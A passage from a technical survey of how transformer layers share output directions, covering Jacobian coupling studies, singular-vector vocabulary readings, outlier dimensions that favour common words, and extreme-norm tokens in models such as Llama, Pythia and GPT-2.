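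This matrix has the same form as the output covariance W·C·Wᵀ, and its leading eigenvector can likewise lie far from u₁. In the toy output matrix with writers (3, 4) and (0, 5), u₁ lies midway between the writers. Suppose the two units read the first coordinate of the stream with opposite signs. When that coordinate is 0, both slopes are 0.5, so a small change in it raises one activation as much as it lowers the other, and the output changes along (3, −1), at right angles to u₁. When the coordinate is 3 and the weights are the same, the second unit's slope is almost zero, so the output changes along the first unit's writer, 18 degrees from u₁.

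The Jacobian also measures only how a sublayer's output changes with its input. A sublayer that added the same large vector at every token would have a Jacobian of zero, even though its output direction never varied.

### Residual alignment in image classifiers

This line of work began with *Residual Alignment*, in which Li and Papyan trained image classifiers with skip connections and linearised their blocks at individual images. They left out the skip connection, which would add the same identity matrix to every Jacobian, and called the remainder the Residual Jacobian. In trained networks they found four properties:

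1. The states of one image at successive blocks lie on a straight line at equal distances.
2. The top singular vectors of different blocks match, and each block's output directions also match its input directions.
3. In fully connected networks, the rank of each Residual Jacobian is at most the number of classes.
4. The top singular value shrinks in inverse proportion to depth.

Their test for the match between blocks i and j is to compute

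U_jᵀ · J_i · V_j

where U_j and V_j hold the top output and input directions of block j. If block i has the same singular vectors in the same order, this product is a diagonal matrix of block i's singular values. If the two blocks are unrelated, every entry is close to zero. Flipping the signs of a matching u and v leaves the diagonal unchanged, so the test needs no absolute values.

Alignment measured with Jacobians is a stricter test than output alignment because each entry depends on how well both the output directions and the input directions match. Two blocks with identical output directions but unrelated input directions would fail this test.

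In a 16-block convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the top 30 directions produced a diagonal for almost every pair among the first eight blocks and among the last seven. The ninth block, between these two groups, changes the image resolution. The pattern was absent before training. When Li and Papyan trained on 4, 6, 8, 10 or 100 classes, the number of shared directions grew with the number of classes, so a classifier's shared directions appear to be tied to the classes it can output. Randomly skipping blocks during training, with a probability of 0.3, strengthened the alignment.

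Li and Papyan found that the alignment disappeared when they removed the skip connections. They made this comparison with 8-block networks, because 16-block networks failed to train without skip connections. Some loss of alignment is unavoidable, because blocks without skip connections have no common coordinates. The result still agrees with what Jeong and colleagues found in toy networks.

Li and Papyan also analysed an idealised model in which each Jacobian can be set freely during training, subject to a penalty on its size. They proved that, for two classes, one of the best solutions gives every block a rank-one Jacobian with the same directions and strength. Such a network would have a single output direction that persists across blocks. In a real network, the Jacobians cannot be set freely, because each block uses the same weights for every input.

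### Coupling between transformer blocks

In *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) applied this test to more than 30 language models, from GPT-2 with 117 million parameters to Llama 3 with 70 billion. They again left out the skip connection around the block. Attention lets a small change at one token affect the update at a later one, so a block has a separate Jacobian for each pair of tokens. They compared layers using the Jacobian for a token's effect on its own update.

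Their coupling score for two blocks is

c = 1 − ‖A − S‖ / (s₁ + … + s_K)

Here A is the product from the test above, restricted to the top K directions. S is the diagonal matrix of the tested block's top K singular values s₁ to s_K, and the double bars again stand for the Frobenius norm. The value is 1 when agreement is perfect.

Unrelated blocks can still score above zero. For them, A is close to zero and the score becomes 1 − ‖S‖/(s₁ + … + s_K). With K = 10, this is about 0 if one singular value is much larger than the rest, but 0.68 if all ten are equal. With K = 410, a tenth of the width of Llama-3.1-8B, it can reach 0.95. One model can therefore score higher than another just because its singular values are more even.

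Plots of A itself avoid this problem. Aubry and colleagues show them for blocks 9 to 16 at the last token of a short prompt about the capital of France. In trained models, the plots have a visible diagonal and small values elsewhere. In untrained models, a diagonal appears only when a block is compared with itself.

Coupling also appears across tokens. The Jacobians for a token's effect on itself matched strongly between different tokens of a prompt. The Jacobians for one token's effect on another also matched, but the strength of the match varied with the pair of tokens. The leading directions are therefore not set independently at each token, which makes it more plausible that the weights largely determine them.

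Aubry and colleagues measured the top ten directions in training checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. Coupling started low and rose throughout training. In the larger model it also became more concentrated between adjacent layers. This fits the result in *Common Origins* that Pythia keeps its alignment, but it suggests that neighbouring layers are similar, not that the whole stack shares one set of directions.

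How coupling varies with depth depends on the model family. On a set of school mathematics problems, a layer's average coupling with all others started low in Llama models, rose in the middle layers, then fell, and rose slightly at the end. In Gemma models, it started fairly high and declined steadily.

#### How straight the path is

If all blocks shared their leading directions, and each block read along the same directions it wrote, a token's state could grow exponentially along a straight line. Aubry and colleagues tested this prediction on the models' actual updates. To compute their line-shape score, they scale every update to length 1, add the updates, and divide the number of layers by the length of the sum. A straight path scores 1. Trained models averaged 4.25 and untrained ones 6.54, so training straightens the path.

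The path remains far from straight. In a 32-layer model, updates at right angles to one another would score 5.7, and a score of 4.25 corresponds to an average cosine of only about 0.025 between the updates of two layers. If each update had a cosine of 0.7 with the previous one and otherwise turned at random, the score would be 2.5. Most of what the blocks write therefore either lies outside any direction shared across the layers or changes sign along that direction from layer to layer.

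#### The correlation with benchmark scores

For each model, Aubry and colleagues averaged the coupling over all pairs of layers and over prompts from six benchmarks, using the top tenth of the singular vectors. They compared this average with the model's score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which publicly ranks models by the same benchmarks. Coupling accounted for 80% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.80, p = 9.99 × 10⁻¹⁰), more than parameter count, depth or width did. The R² and p-value imply a sample of about 25 models.

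The sample is less informative than its size suggests, because it includes several versions of the same model, such as Llama 2 and its coding variants. Coupling also grows during training, so more training could raise both coupling and scores without either affecting the other. Pythia 12B was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and scored 38.8, while Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion and scored 62.4.

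Architecture is another possible cause. The lowest scores mostly belong to older models with GELU sublayers, such as GPT-2 and Pythia, while gated models such as Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Qwen2 7B scored between 62 and 68. If coupling rises with the score, gated models should tend to be more coupled, the opposite of what would happen if SwiGLU removed alignment. But the score's dependence on the spread of singular values could also explain the difference between these groups.

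Aubry and colleagues found an even closer relationship in three small image transformers trained on CIFAR-10, where coupling accounted for 93% of the variation in test accuracy. But the data points were checkpoints from the three training runs, and almost any quantity that rises steadily during training would correlate with accuracy across those checkpoints.

These results don't show that raising a model's coupling would improve it. When Jeong and colleagues shrank the initial weights of their toy networks, alignment rose but accuracy fell.

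#### Attention and feed-forward sublayers together

The results also can't be credited to the feed-forward sublayers, because the Jacobians cover whole blocks. Where the feed-forward sublayer follows attention, the block's Jacobian is

J = J_att + J_ff + J_ff · J_att

with J_att and J_ff the Jacobians of the two sublayers. The last term arises because attention changes the feed-forward sublayer's input. Attention alone could supply the shared directions, and in the weights of Llama-3.1-8B its output matrix is in fact the better aligned of the two.

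Vo and Tong, in *Analyzing Spectral Information of Transformers*, computed separate Jacobians for GPT-2's attention and feed-forward sublayers, so separating the two is feasible. Their findings are about how strongly each layer can amplify a signal, not whether layers share directions.

### Equivalent linear mappings

An ordinary Jacobian predicts how the output changes, but multiplying it by the input does not give the output itself. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, constructs a matrix that does. The method treats each nonlinear step as an input-dependent factor times the input, and holds the factor at the value it takes on the actual prompt. In RMSNorm this is the division by the vector's size, and in attention it is the weights on earlier tokens. For SwiGLU, Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, an earlier version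 of the work, freezes the gate. A gated sublayer then becomes

W_down · D₂ · W_up

without the D₁ term of the ordinary Jacobian. The result, which Golden calls the detached Jacobian, reproduces the model's output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, with one matrix for each input token.

Despite this accuracy, the singular vectors are not unique. Many matrices turn a given input into a given output, and a different choice of what to freeze would yield different directions. The matrix is also valid only for the prompt it came from.

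Golden tracked the leading output directions of the map from the embeddings to each layer's output in Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, on the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the". Over the first ten layers, the top two directions had little in common with those of the final layer. From layer 11, they began to move closer to the final layer's directions.

Similarity between later layers would be weak evidence that they write to the same directions, because the skip connections copy earlier directions into every later cumulative map. Multiplying many matrices can also align directions by itself. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) demonstrates this in gated linear networks, where the leading directions of the full product align with those of partial products as depth spreads the singular values apart.

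For feed-forward sublayers alone, Golden reports the stable rank of the maps, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A value of 1 means that all of a map's output lies along a single direction. In the maps from the embeddings to each sublayer's output, the stable rank fell with depth, apart from a slight rise at layer 3. The leading direction therefore becomes more dominant in later layers, but stable rank does not show whether neighbouring sublayers share that direction.

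### From one layer's output to the next layer's input

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, used ordinary Jacobians to analyse Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They measured the overlap between the top 64 output directions of one block and the top 64 input directions of the next, which is a subspace version of the output-to-input match that Ji and Telgarsky studied. They did not compare the output directions of different blocks with each other.

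With 64 directions in a 4,096-dimensional stream, the chance level is 0.016. Multiplying an overlap by 64 gives the total squared cosine between the two sets, which is exactly 1 at chance, so one perfectly matched direction would roughly double the chance overlap.

| Model | With skip connection, relative to chance | Without skip connection, relative to chance |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 1.0 | 1.0 |
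| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.64 | small rise in late layers |

In Llama, the average excess over chance is less than a quarter of one matched direction. This conflicts with the idealised picture of straight-line growth, in which blocks read along the directions they write. It is compatible with the output alignment of 0.70 in the same model's weights, because the two quantities are independent.

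In trained OLMo, by contrast, the overlap without the skip connection reached 0.09 to 0.15 between layers 6 and 14, equivalent to roughly five to nine matched directions above chance. The untrained model showed no such rise, so Fernando and Guitchounts attribute it to training. They leave open whether the rise is a general feature of trained transformers or specific to OLMo's design and training recipe.

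Their method may miss some of the structure. They passed each token's state through an isolated copy of the block, so attention could not use any other tokens. They also averaged the Jacobians over 1,000 text samples before extracting the singular vectors, which weakens any direction that varies from token to token. Aubry and colleagues, by contrast, kept the prompt's context and compared Jacobians at individual tokens.

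#### Does a narrow channel need shared directions?

Fernando and Guitchounts also multiplied the Jacobians of all layers, this time with the skip connections included, to see how many directions of a small change to the first layer's input survive to the end. They measured this with the effective rank, which equals n when n directions are equally strong. The effective rank was about 7 out of 4,096 dimensions for Llama and about 6 for Gemma. For OLMo, it fell from 326 before training to about 42 after.

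A control experiment tested whether the narrow channel depends on layers sharing directions. It gave each layer's Jacobian an independent random rotation, which preserves the matrix's internal structure but destroys its relation to other layers. In Llama, the effective rank rose only from 7.1 to 16.5, so most of the narrowing doesn't depend on alignment between layers. In OLMo, it rose from 55.5 (taken from a separate computation of the same quantity) to 305, close to the untrained level. OLMo's channel therefore needs the directions of different layers to be aligned in order to be narrow, which is consistent with its higher output-to-input overlap.

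### Where Jacobians and weights agree

| Measurement | Part of the model | Directions compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output alignment | W_down alone | outputs of adjacent layers | 0.70 in Llama-3.1-8B |
| Block coupling | whole block at one token | outputs and inputs jointly, all pairs of layers | present in trained models, absent in untrained ones |
| Detached Jacobian | all layers up to a given one | outputs, against the final layer | little match in the first 10 of 28 layers of Llama 3.2 3B |
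| Output-to-input overlap | whole block, averaged over tokens | outputs of one layer, inputs of the next | near chance in Llama 3.1 8B, 3.8 times chance in OLMo 3 7B |

Both kinds of evidence indicate that alignment comes from training and that skip connections help create it. Min and Wang found that whole output matrices are more alike in neighbouring layers than in distant ones, and Aubry and colleagues found the same for block Jacobians.

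Results for residual image networks conflict. Jeong and colleagues found chance-level output alignment in the writing convolutions of ResNet-50, whereas Li and Papyan found well-matched Jacobians in similar networks. Batch normalisation could explain the difference, since a Jacobian includes its rescaling of each channel and the raw weights do not. But Li and Papyan also trained their networks with unusually heavy weight decay, which strengthens the match, so the two results are not directly comparable.

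The two methods have not yet measured the same thing in transformers. Output alignment covers only the feed-forward sublayer and does not depend on the input text, while the coupling results come from real text but include attention. To connect them, one could compute J_ff at many tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and compare its leading output direction with u₁ of W_down and with J_ff's leading output direction in other layers. The connection may be weak, since Staats and colleagues found a poor match between one of this model's output matrices and its activations.

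## What the dominant output directions carry

Neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B write most strongly in similar directions, but we can't tell what they write from an alignment of 0.70. The shared direction could be a feature, in which case the amount written along it would depend on some recognisable property of the text. It could be a general push that layers give to nearly every token, such as one towards common words. Or a few coordinates could be so large in every layer's u₁ that the vectors look alike even if their other coordinates differ. These explanations can overlap, since a push towards common words may consist mainly of a few large coordinates.

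### Reading a direction through the vocabulary

The usual way to interpret an output direction is to find the words it makes more likely. After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each vocabulary item. This gives each item a score, or logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Leaving normalisation aside, adding c·u to the final stream changes the logit of token t by

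c · (wₜ · u)

where wₜ is the token's row. Researchers sort the vocabulary by wₜ · u and read the top of the list. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so they need to read the bottom as well.

The toy output matrix from earlier has u₁ = (0.32, 0.95). For a vocabulary of three tokens with rows (0, 2), (2, 0) and (−1, −1), adding u₁ to the stream changes the logits by 1.90, 0.63 and −1.26, which makes the first token more likely. If (0, 5) were added to every row, all three logits would rise by a further 4.74, but the probabilities would stay the same because softmax depends only on differences between logits. A direction can therefore change the logits a lot while barely changing the prediction.

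Ranking the vocabulary by how well each item matches a direction produces top items even when the direction is random. In a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, about 50,000 items, the best match for a random direction typically lies more than four standard deviations above the average. The top items are evidence of meaning only if they have something in common, which is partly a matter of judgement. The method also suits late layers better than early ones, because an early layer may write a direction for later layers to use, and its effect on the output then depends on how they use it.

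Interpretability researchers began reading the singular vectors of GPT-2's feed-forward matrices this way in 2022. Many of the leading directions produced lists of tokens with a clear theme, such as politics or online business, while random matrices produced none. The first direction was usually an exception, and its list tended to have very common words at one end and very rare tokens at the other.

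Human labellers and GPT-3 differed on whether such a direction is interpretable. The human labellers mostly rejected the first direction and accepted those just below it. GPT-3's labels did not show this drop at the first direction, but its prompt included a list of common function words as an example of a shared theme. Both results are consistent with a first direction that separates common tokens from rare ones.

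### Strength and use

A direction can be strong and easy to read yet play no part in a given task. Ahmad and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Small by learning a mask between 0 and 1 for every singular direction. A mask of 1 keeps the direction's value from the real prompt, and a mask of 0 replaces it with the value from a slightly altered prompt that has a different answer. Training keeps the masked model's predictions close to the original model's while penalising the sum of the masks, so only directions that matter for the task should keep a high mask.

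On a task that requires naming the person who receives something in a sentence, keeping about 9% of the directions was enough to match the full model's answer 77% of the time. On a task that requires completing a year so that it is later than an earlier one, about 5% of the directions were kept and the answers matched only 33% of the time, although that task has many correct completions. The selected directions reproduced the model's answers much better than an equal number with the largest singular values, so the size of a direction's singular value is a poor guide to whether a task depends on it.

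The clearest example comes from two attention heads that affect the choice between "he" and "she". Both have a leading output direction whose vocabulary list consists of feminine pronouns (numbering starts at 0):

| Leading direction | Singular value | Average input, "he" prompts | Average input, "she" prompts | Difference in output | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 11, head 7 | 22.07 | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.4 | 0.00001 |
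| Layer 10, head 9 | 9.15 | −0.273 | 0.652 | 8.5 | 1.00 |

The difference in output is the singular value times the difference between the two inputs. The first head writes about 17 units along its direction whatever the prompt. The second has a much smaller singular value, but its output differs twenty times as much between the two kinds of prompt. Neither the singular value nor the vocabulary list distinguishes the constant output from the useful signal, so one has to run the model on text.

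Ahmad and colleagues also replaced the inputs to the gender-related directions with their averages for the opposite gender. This flipped 83.5% of "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of "she" predictions to "he". To flip every prediction both ways, they had to make the change five times as large. They added the change directly to the final residual stream, so the experiment mainly confirms the vocabulary reading and does not test how later layers use these directions.

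These interpreted directions all belong to attention heads. For feed-forward sublayers, the evidence is the learned masks, which keep only a few directions per layer. Ahmad and colleagues do not assign a function to any feed-forward direction or intervene on one. They also fold the biases into the matrices before decomposition, so their strongest feed-forward direction may differ from the u₁ of W_down alone.

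#### What the activations amplify

Staats and colleagues compared right singular vectors with the main patterns in a matrix's inputs and found that the match depends on the singular value. In the tenth block of BERT, an older transformer with 768 dimensions, the best cosines exceeded 0.5 for directions whose singular values lay outside the Marchenko–Pastur range and were much lower for those inside it. The best of 768 random matches would reach only about 0.12.

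After 1,000 training steps in Pythia, the directions with the largest singular values already matched the activations. In the output matrix of the tenth block, the directions with the smallest singular values began to match the activations only late in training.

To see which directions Pythia depends on, Staats and colleagues took all its matrices of one type and removed a tenth of their singular values at a time. Removing the largest tenth increased perplexity the most, but in the feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth increased it more than removing a tenth from the middle. BERT depended on its smallest singular values mainly after fine-tuning. Removing them before fine-tuning on a set of yes/no questions had little effect on its final accuracy, but removing them afterwards reduced accuracy sharply.

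Small singular values can matter because training can lower singular values as well as raise them. In an output matrix, a very small singular value marks a direction in the residual stream that the layer hardly writes to. Neighbouring layers might share such directions, for instance because this preserves information that another layer has stored there. Output alignment can't detect this because it uses only u₁, and the σ²-weighted version gives the weakest directions almost no weight.

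These results don't show what u₁ carries, because the matches concern W_down's inputs rather than its outputs. The Pythia model used has a 1,024-dimensional residual stream, so the largest tenth of W_down's singular values covers about 100 directions, and the importance of that group can't be attributed to the first direction.

### How one coordinate can produce a high cosine

The vectors (6, 1, 2, 2) and (6, 2, 1, −2) have a dot product of 36 + 2 + 2 − 4 = 36, and each has a squared length of 45, so their cosine similarity is 0.80. Without the first coordinate, the dot product would be zero, so the similarity comes entirely from that one large entry.

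If two vectors have the same entries in a few coordinates and are unrelated elsewhere, their cosine is roughly the share of squared length that those coordinates hold. A single shared coordinate would produce Llama-3.1-8B's alignment of 0.70 if its entry in u₁ were 0.84. Ten coordinates with entries of magnitude 0.26 would have the same effect, provided their signs matched between the vectors, up to an overall flip. A typical entry of a random direction in this model has magnitude of about 0.016, so even the ten smaller entries would stand out.

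Calling an alignment that comes from a few large coordinates a shared direction across thousands of dimensions would be misleading. If every layer had the same large coordinates, the alignment would also persist across the whole stack, whereas a direction that turns gradually with depth would become less aligned between distant layers.

### Outlier dimensions and common words

Some coordinates in language models are large, and those at the last layer are known to favor frequent tokens. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) ran eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 50,000 passages from Wikipedia and examined the vector that the unembedding receives. They call a coordinate an outlier dimension if its median size across the passages falls within the top 1% of all values. The models had between 4 and 38 of these, out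 of 3,584 to 5,120 coordinates.

Macocco and colleagues set Pythia-12B's 36 outlier dimensions to zero, which lowered its accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0% to 34.3%. Zeroing 36 random dimensions changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Zeroing the outlier dimensions also made the predictions more varied, raising the number of distinct tokens from 7,504 to 11,116. When the researchers kept only the outlier dimensions, the model predicted 195 distinct tokens and chose "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages.

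These outlier coordinates act almost like a constant. Even in contexts where Pythia-12B correctly predicts "States", they add about 5 to the logit of "the", which multiplies its odds by about 150 relative to a token whose logit they leave unchanged. The model still predicts "States" because the other 5,084 coordinates together more than offset this.

#### The link to singular vectors

To find the source of the large values, Macocco and colleagues decomposed the output matrix of the last feed-forward sublayer. They looked in its left singular vectors for spikes, defined as entries more than three standard deviations from the vector's mean. In Pythia-12B, four of the seven spikes in u₁ fell on outlier dimensions, as did 25 of the 43 in u₂. If the spikes were placed at random, the expected numbers would be 0.05 and 0.3. The last feed-forward sublayer therefore writes strongly to the coordinates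 that favour common words.

This does not show that spikes dominate u₁. In 5,120 dimensions, an entry with a size of about 0.04 can count as a spike, and seven entries of that size would hold just over 1% of the squared length. A vector with normally distributed entries would have about 14 spikes by this definition. u₁ is unusual in where its spikes fall, not in how many it has. The share of its squared length in the outlier dimensions would be more useful for explaining high cosines.

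In Pythia-12B, the outlier dimensions also coincide with 16 of the 52 spikes in the final LayerNorm's weights and 20 of the 39 in its biases, so the output matrix isn't the only source. In Llama-3-8B, the feed-forward matrix appears to be the only source among those tested.

The link to common words held in five of the eight models, namely Pythia, Mistral, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen. In OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B, removing the outlier dimensions barely changed accuracy. In StableLM-12B, removing them reduced accuracy from 49.4% to 30.2% but made the predictions less varied. Both groups include SwiGLU models, so gating does not determine what the outlier dimensions do.

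Outlier dimensions can't explain alignment across all layers, because most of those found at the last layer are not outliers in earlier layers. The last few layers may align because they all promote common words through these dimensions. The middle layers must either promote common words through other dimensions or align for a different reason.

### Tokens of extreme norm

A different kind of large value appears in the middle layers, but only at certain tokens. In many language models, the first token of a text has a residual stream vector far longer than those of other tokens. Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025) traced where these vectors come from in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*. They collected all vectors longer than 500 at every layer of LLaMA2-7B, using 1,000 text samples. The vectors pointed in nearly the same direction regardless of the text, with an average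 angle of 3.1 degrees between pairs.

To predict this direction from the weights, they approximated each layer by a single matrix,

L = I + A + F + F·A

where A describes attention when a token attends only to itself, and F is a linear approximation of the feed-forward sublayer. The first token of a text can attend only to itself, so leaving out the other tokens is exact in that case. Wang and colleagues then compared the leading left singular vector of L with the direction of the long vectors.

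| Layer of LLaMA2-7B | Angle to the extreme-norm direction | Effect on the long vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.05 degrees | creates them |
| 3 to 30 | large | leave them nearly unchanged |
| 31 | 2.93 degrees | shrinks them |

The feed-forward sublayer of layer 2 causes the jump, raising the average length of first-token vectors from 3.49 to 932. The trigger is a vector's component along the leading input direction of F. Just before the sublayer, this component is about 1.5 for a first token and much smaller for most tokens in second position. When Wang and colleagues removed this component, the extreme norms disappeared, but the model generated poor text.

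Some tokens, such as the first full stop in a text, reach an extreme norm even when they are not in the first position. Attention plays little part for these tokens. With all attention sublayers removed, the full stop, its Chinese equivalent, the line break and the marker that opens a text were still among the five tokens with the largest norms.

Layer 31 reverses the effect. Its update to a long vector x is close to −x, so x must be close to an eigenvector of L − I with a negative eigenvalue, and Wang and colleagues found such an eigenvector. Based on the angles in the table, the leading output directions of layers 2 and 31 are at most 9 degrees apart, an absolute cosine of at least 0.98. Layer 31 therefore erases what layer 2, at the other end of the stack, wrote along almost the same direction.

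This is the clearest known case of a shared output direction with an identified function. The layers between those that share it have other leading directions, so the direction doesn't change gradually from layer to layer, and only the skip connections preserve the long vectors across them. The shared direction would therefore contribute nothing to the high average alignment of adjacent layers, and only comparing all pairs of layers would reveal it.

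The extreme-norm direction marks the first position and a few delimiters, and has little to do with the meaning of a text. It remains stable when developers fine-tune the model, so Wang and colleagues propose using it as a signature to detect whether one model derives from another. The direction consists largely of a few fixed coordinates. The outlier dimensions that favor common words at the last layer are also a few very large coordinates that serve a function, but Macocco and colleagues stress that the two phenomena are otherwise distinct, because outlier dimensions are large for most inputs.

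These angles describe whole layers, including attention and the skip connection, not W_down alone. The jump happens in the feed-forward sublayer, so layer 2's output matrix must be able to write strongly along this direction, but its u₁ could still differ somewhat from it.

### Do layers write where the unembedding reads?

If shared output directions served mainly to raise or lower the probability of certain words, they should lie where the unembedding is most sensitive. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, measured how far this holds for output matrices in general. They took the top 50 right singular vectors of the unembedding, the directions in the residual stream that affect the logits most strongly. The space these span is the prediction subspace. With Π for the projection onto it, they computed

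(‖ΠW‖² / ‖W‖²) / (50/d)

for each output matrix W. The first part is the share of the matrix's squared strength that lies in the prediction subspace, and dividing by 50/d compares it with chance. The results are averages over all layers and over both attention and feed-forward output matrices.

| Training step, Pythia-410M | Share relative to chance |
|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 2.52 |
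| 4,000 | 2.08 |
| 16,000 | 1.59 |
| 143,000 (final) | 1.30 |

The share of what the output matrices can write that lies in the prediction subspace rose early in training, peaked at about 12%, and then fell partway back. It also declined during training in two other models, from 1.30 to 1.03 times chance in OLMo-2-1B and from about 1.6 to 1.2 times chance in Amber-7B. In a finished model, most of what the output matrices can write lies outside the directions that affect the logits most.

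The dominant direction could be an exception because it makes up only a small part of each matrix. In Pythia-410M, a u₁ with 1.5% of the squared strength could account for the final value of 1.30 if it lay entirely in the prediction subspace and all other directions overlapped that subspace at chance level. The same calculation for OLMo-2-1B gives only 0.08%, less than twice the share of an average direction. Unless the other directions in OLMo-2-1B overlap the prediction subspace less than chance, a typical u₁ there either lies mostly outside the subspace or is barely stronger than an average direction.

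#### Why a shared direction might begin with word frequency

The errors that reach the output matrices explain the early peak. At step 1,000 in Pythia-410M, the 50 strongest directions of these errors overlapped with the prediction subspace about five times as much as expected by chance. By the end of training, the overlap had fallen to about twice the chance level.

Combined with the gradient argument from the training experiments, this suggests what neighbouring layers first come to share. If a layer's activations have a large part in common across tokens, the leading output direction of its gradient is close to the sum of all the errors. Ruscio and Thompson give the error at the input to the unembedding for one token as W_Uᵀ(p − e), where W_U is the unembedding, p holds the predicted probabilities, and e has a 1 for the correct next token and 0 elsewhere. Summed over a large batch of text,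 this becomes

W_Uᵀ · (predicted counts − actual counts)

At the start of training, the model gives every token a similar probability, so it greatly underestimates the common ones. The first training steps therefore push all layers towards predicting common tokens. This prediction is derived rather than measured, and the derivation ignores how later layers transform the error.

Evidence from early training is consistent with this. Macocco and colleagues found that after 500 steps, Pythia-12B predicted only 667 distinct tokens and overused words such as "the" and "of". It had only one outlier dimension then, and the larger group appeared around steps 3,000 to 4,000. The model therefore learned to favour common words before it had the specialised coordinates for doing so. *Common Origins* also found that alignment between layers forms early and starts at the output end, where the error has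 passed through the fewest layers.

#### Specific meanings outside the strongest directions

An editing experiment suggests that the directions the unembedding reads most strongly are a poor place to look for specific meanings. Ruscio and Thompson averaged the unembedding rows of a set of words, such as capitals or chemical elements, and halved what Pythia-410M's output matrices write along the resulting direction. They then repeated the edit using only the part of this direction inside the prediction subspace, and again using only the part outside it. Editing the inside part lowered the log-probability of the target words by 3.0 to 3.6, but doubled or tripled the model's perplexity on other text. Editing the outside part lowered the log-probability by 1.3 to 1.5 without measurably raising perplexity on that text.

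Random directions within the prediction subspace had almost no effect, so the damage did not come merely from writing less in that subspace. Averaging rows keeps whatever all tokens have in common, and the model may need this common part for text in general. The experiment used 60 prompts and one small model, and its directions came from the unembedding rather than u₁.

### Which explanation fits best

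The evidence suggests that a shared u₁ carries a general push rather than a specific feature. In GPT-2, the first direction usually separates common from rare tokens, while lower-ranked directions carry more specific themes. At the last layer of Pythia-12B, the strongest output directions feed coordinates that favour common words almost regardless of context. The gradient argument explains why neighbouring layers might acquire such a push together.

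Large coordinates probably partly explain why directions agree at the ends of the stack, where the model uses them to apply a push or mark a position. The explanation is less clear for the middle layers, which account for most of the adjacent pairs in Llama-3.1-8B. Neither last-layer outlier dimensions nor extreme-norm tokens explain the agreement there.

None of these studies took a direction that several feed-forward sublayers share and checked what it does. Three measurements on the same model would separate the explanations:

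| Measurement | Specific feature | General push | A few large coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary list of u₁ in each layer | a theme that recurs across layers | common words against rare ones, or no theme | no prediction |
| Amount written along u₁ on real text | varies with the content | large average, little variation | no prediction |
| Alignment after deleting the largest rows of W_down and recomputing u₁ | stays high | stays high unless the push uses those rows | falls to chance |

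The deletion test requires only the weights, and the vocabulary lists require the weights and the unembedding. Measuring the amount written along u₁ requires running the model, but this measurement is the most important of the three for telling a feature from a constant. For example, one direction in the last layer of GPT-2 Small had a clear list of feminine pronouns but carried almost no information about gender.

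## What later layers do with what earlier layers wrote

Even if a shared output direction carries a feature, output alignment shows only that neighbouring layers can both write along it. The later layer may add to the earlier layer's contribution, remove it, leave it alone or use it to compute something else. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing what makes a layer write, so the useful evidence comes from studying input and output directions together, intervening on running models, or tracking features with learned dictionaries.

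### Four processes with the same alignment

Take two perpendicular directions p and q of length 1, and suppose layer 10 writes a feature into the residual stream as 4p. Layer 11 can then do any of the following:

| Process | Layer 11 adds | Stream afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Carry it forward | nothing | 4p |
| Write it again and strengthen it | 3p | 7p |
| Cancel it | −3p | p |
| Read it and turn it into something else | 3q | 4p + 3q |

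The output alignment of the two layers can be 1 in every row. The skip connection alone can carry a feature forward, whatever layer 11's dominant output direction is. A layer that turns p into q may still have p as its u₁ and write q along one of its weaker output directions.

The same singular component of a layer's output matrix can strengthen or cancel what earlier layers wrote. If the leading component of layer 11's output matrix is 5·p·vᵀ, hidden activations of 0.6v add 3p to the stream and activations of −0.6v add −3p. The sign of u₁ is arbitrary, so we can't use it to tell which of the two happens.

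The sign becomes meaningful once we include what triggers the write. Let J be the Jacobian of layer 11's feed-forward update. Raising the stream's component along p by a small amount ε changes the update's component along p by ε·pᵀJp. Layer 11 therefore reinforces the increase if pᵀJp is positive and counteracts it if pᵀJp is negative. Replacing p with −p leaves pᵀJp unchanged, so the arbitrary choice of sign for p does not affect the result.

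If hidden unit h has reader rₕ and writer wₕ, then J is the sum of wₕrₕᵀ over all units, and

pᵀJp = Σₕ (p·wₕ)(rₕ·p)

Averaged over all directions p in a d-dimensional stream, this equals (1/d)·Σₕ rₕ·wₕ. So whether a layer tends to reinforce or oppose what is already in the stream depends on the angle between each unit's reader rₕ and its writer wₕ.

A feature can also go through several of these processes in turn. In LLaMA2-7B, for example, layer 2 writes the extreme-norm vectors described in the previous section, layers 3 to 30 carry them forward, and layer 31 cancels them.

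### Hidden units that oppose what activates them

Oh and colleagues measured the relation between reader and writer for every hidden unit in several models. Their pairing coordinate is

m = r̄ · w

Here r̄ is the unit's effective reader, the gradient of its activation with respect to the stream, averaged over a sample of tokens. This gradient includes the slope of the activation function and the effect of normalisation. A unit is opposed if m is negative, meaning its writer points against the direction that activates it, and amplifying if m is positive. The sum in the average above is the total of m over a layer's units.

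An opposed unit can write in a new direction as well as cancel part of what it read. For example, a unit with reader (1, 0) and writer (−0.6, 0.8) has an m of −0.6. If the stream is (2, 0) and the unit's activation is 2, the unit adds (−1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, 1.6). This removes more than half of what the unit read and adds a component perpendicular to it.

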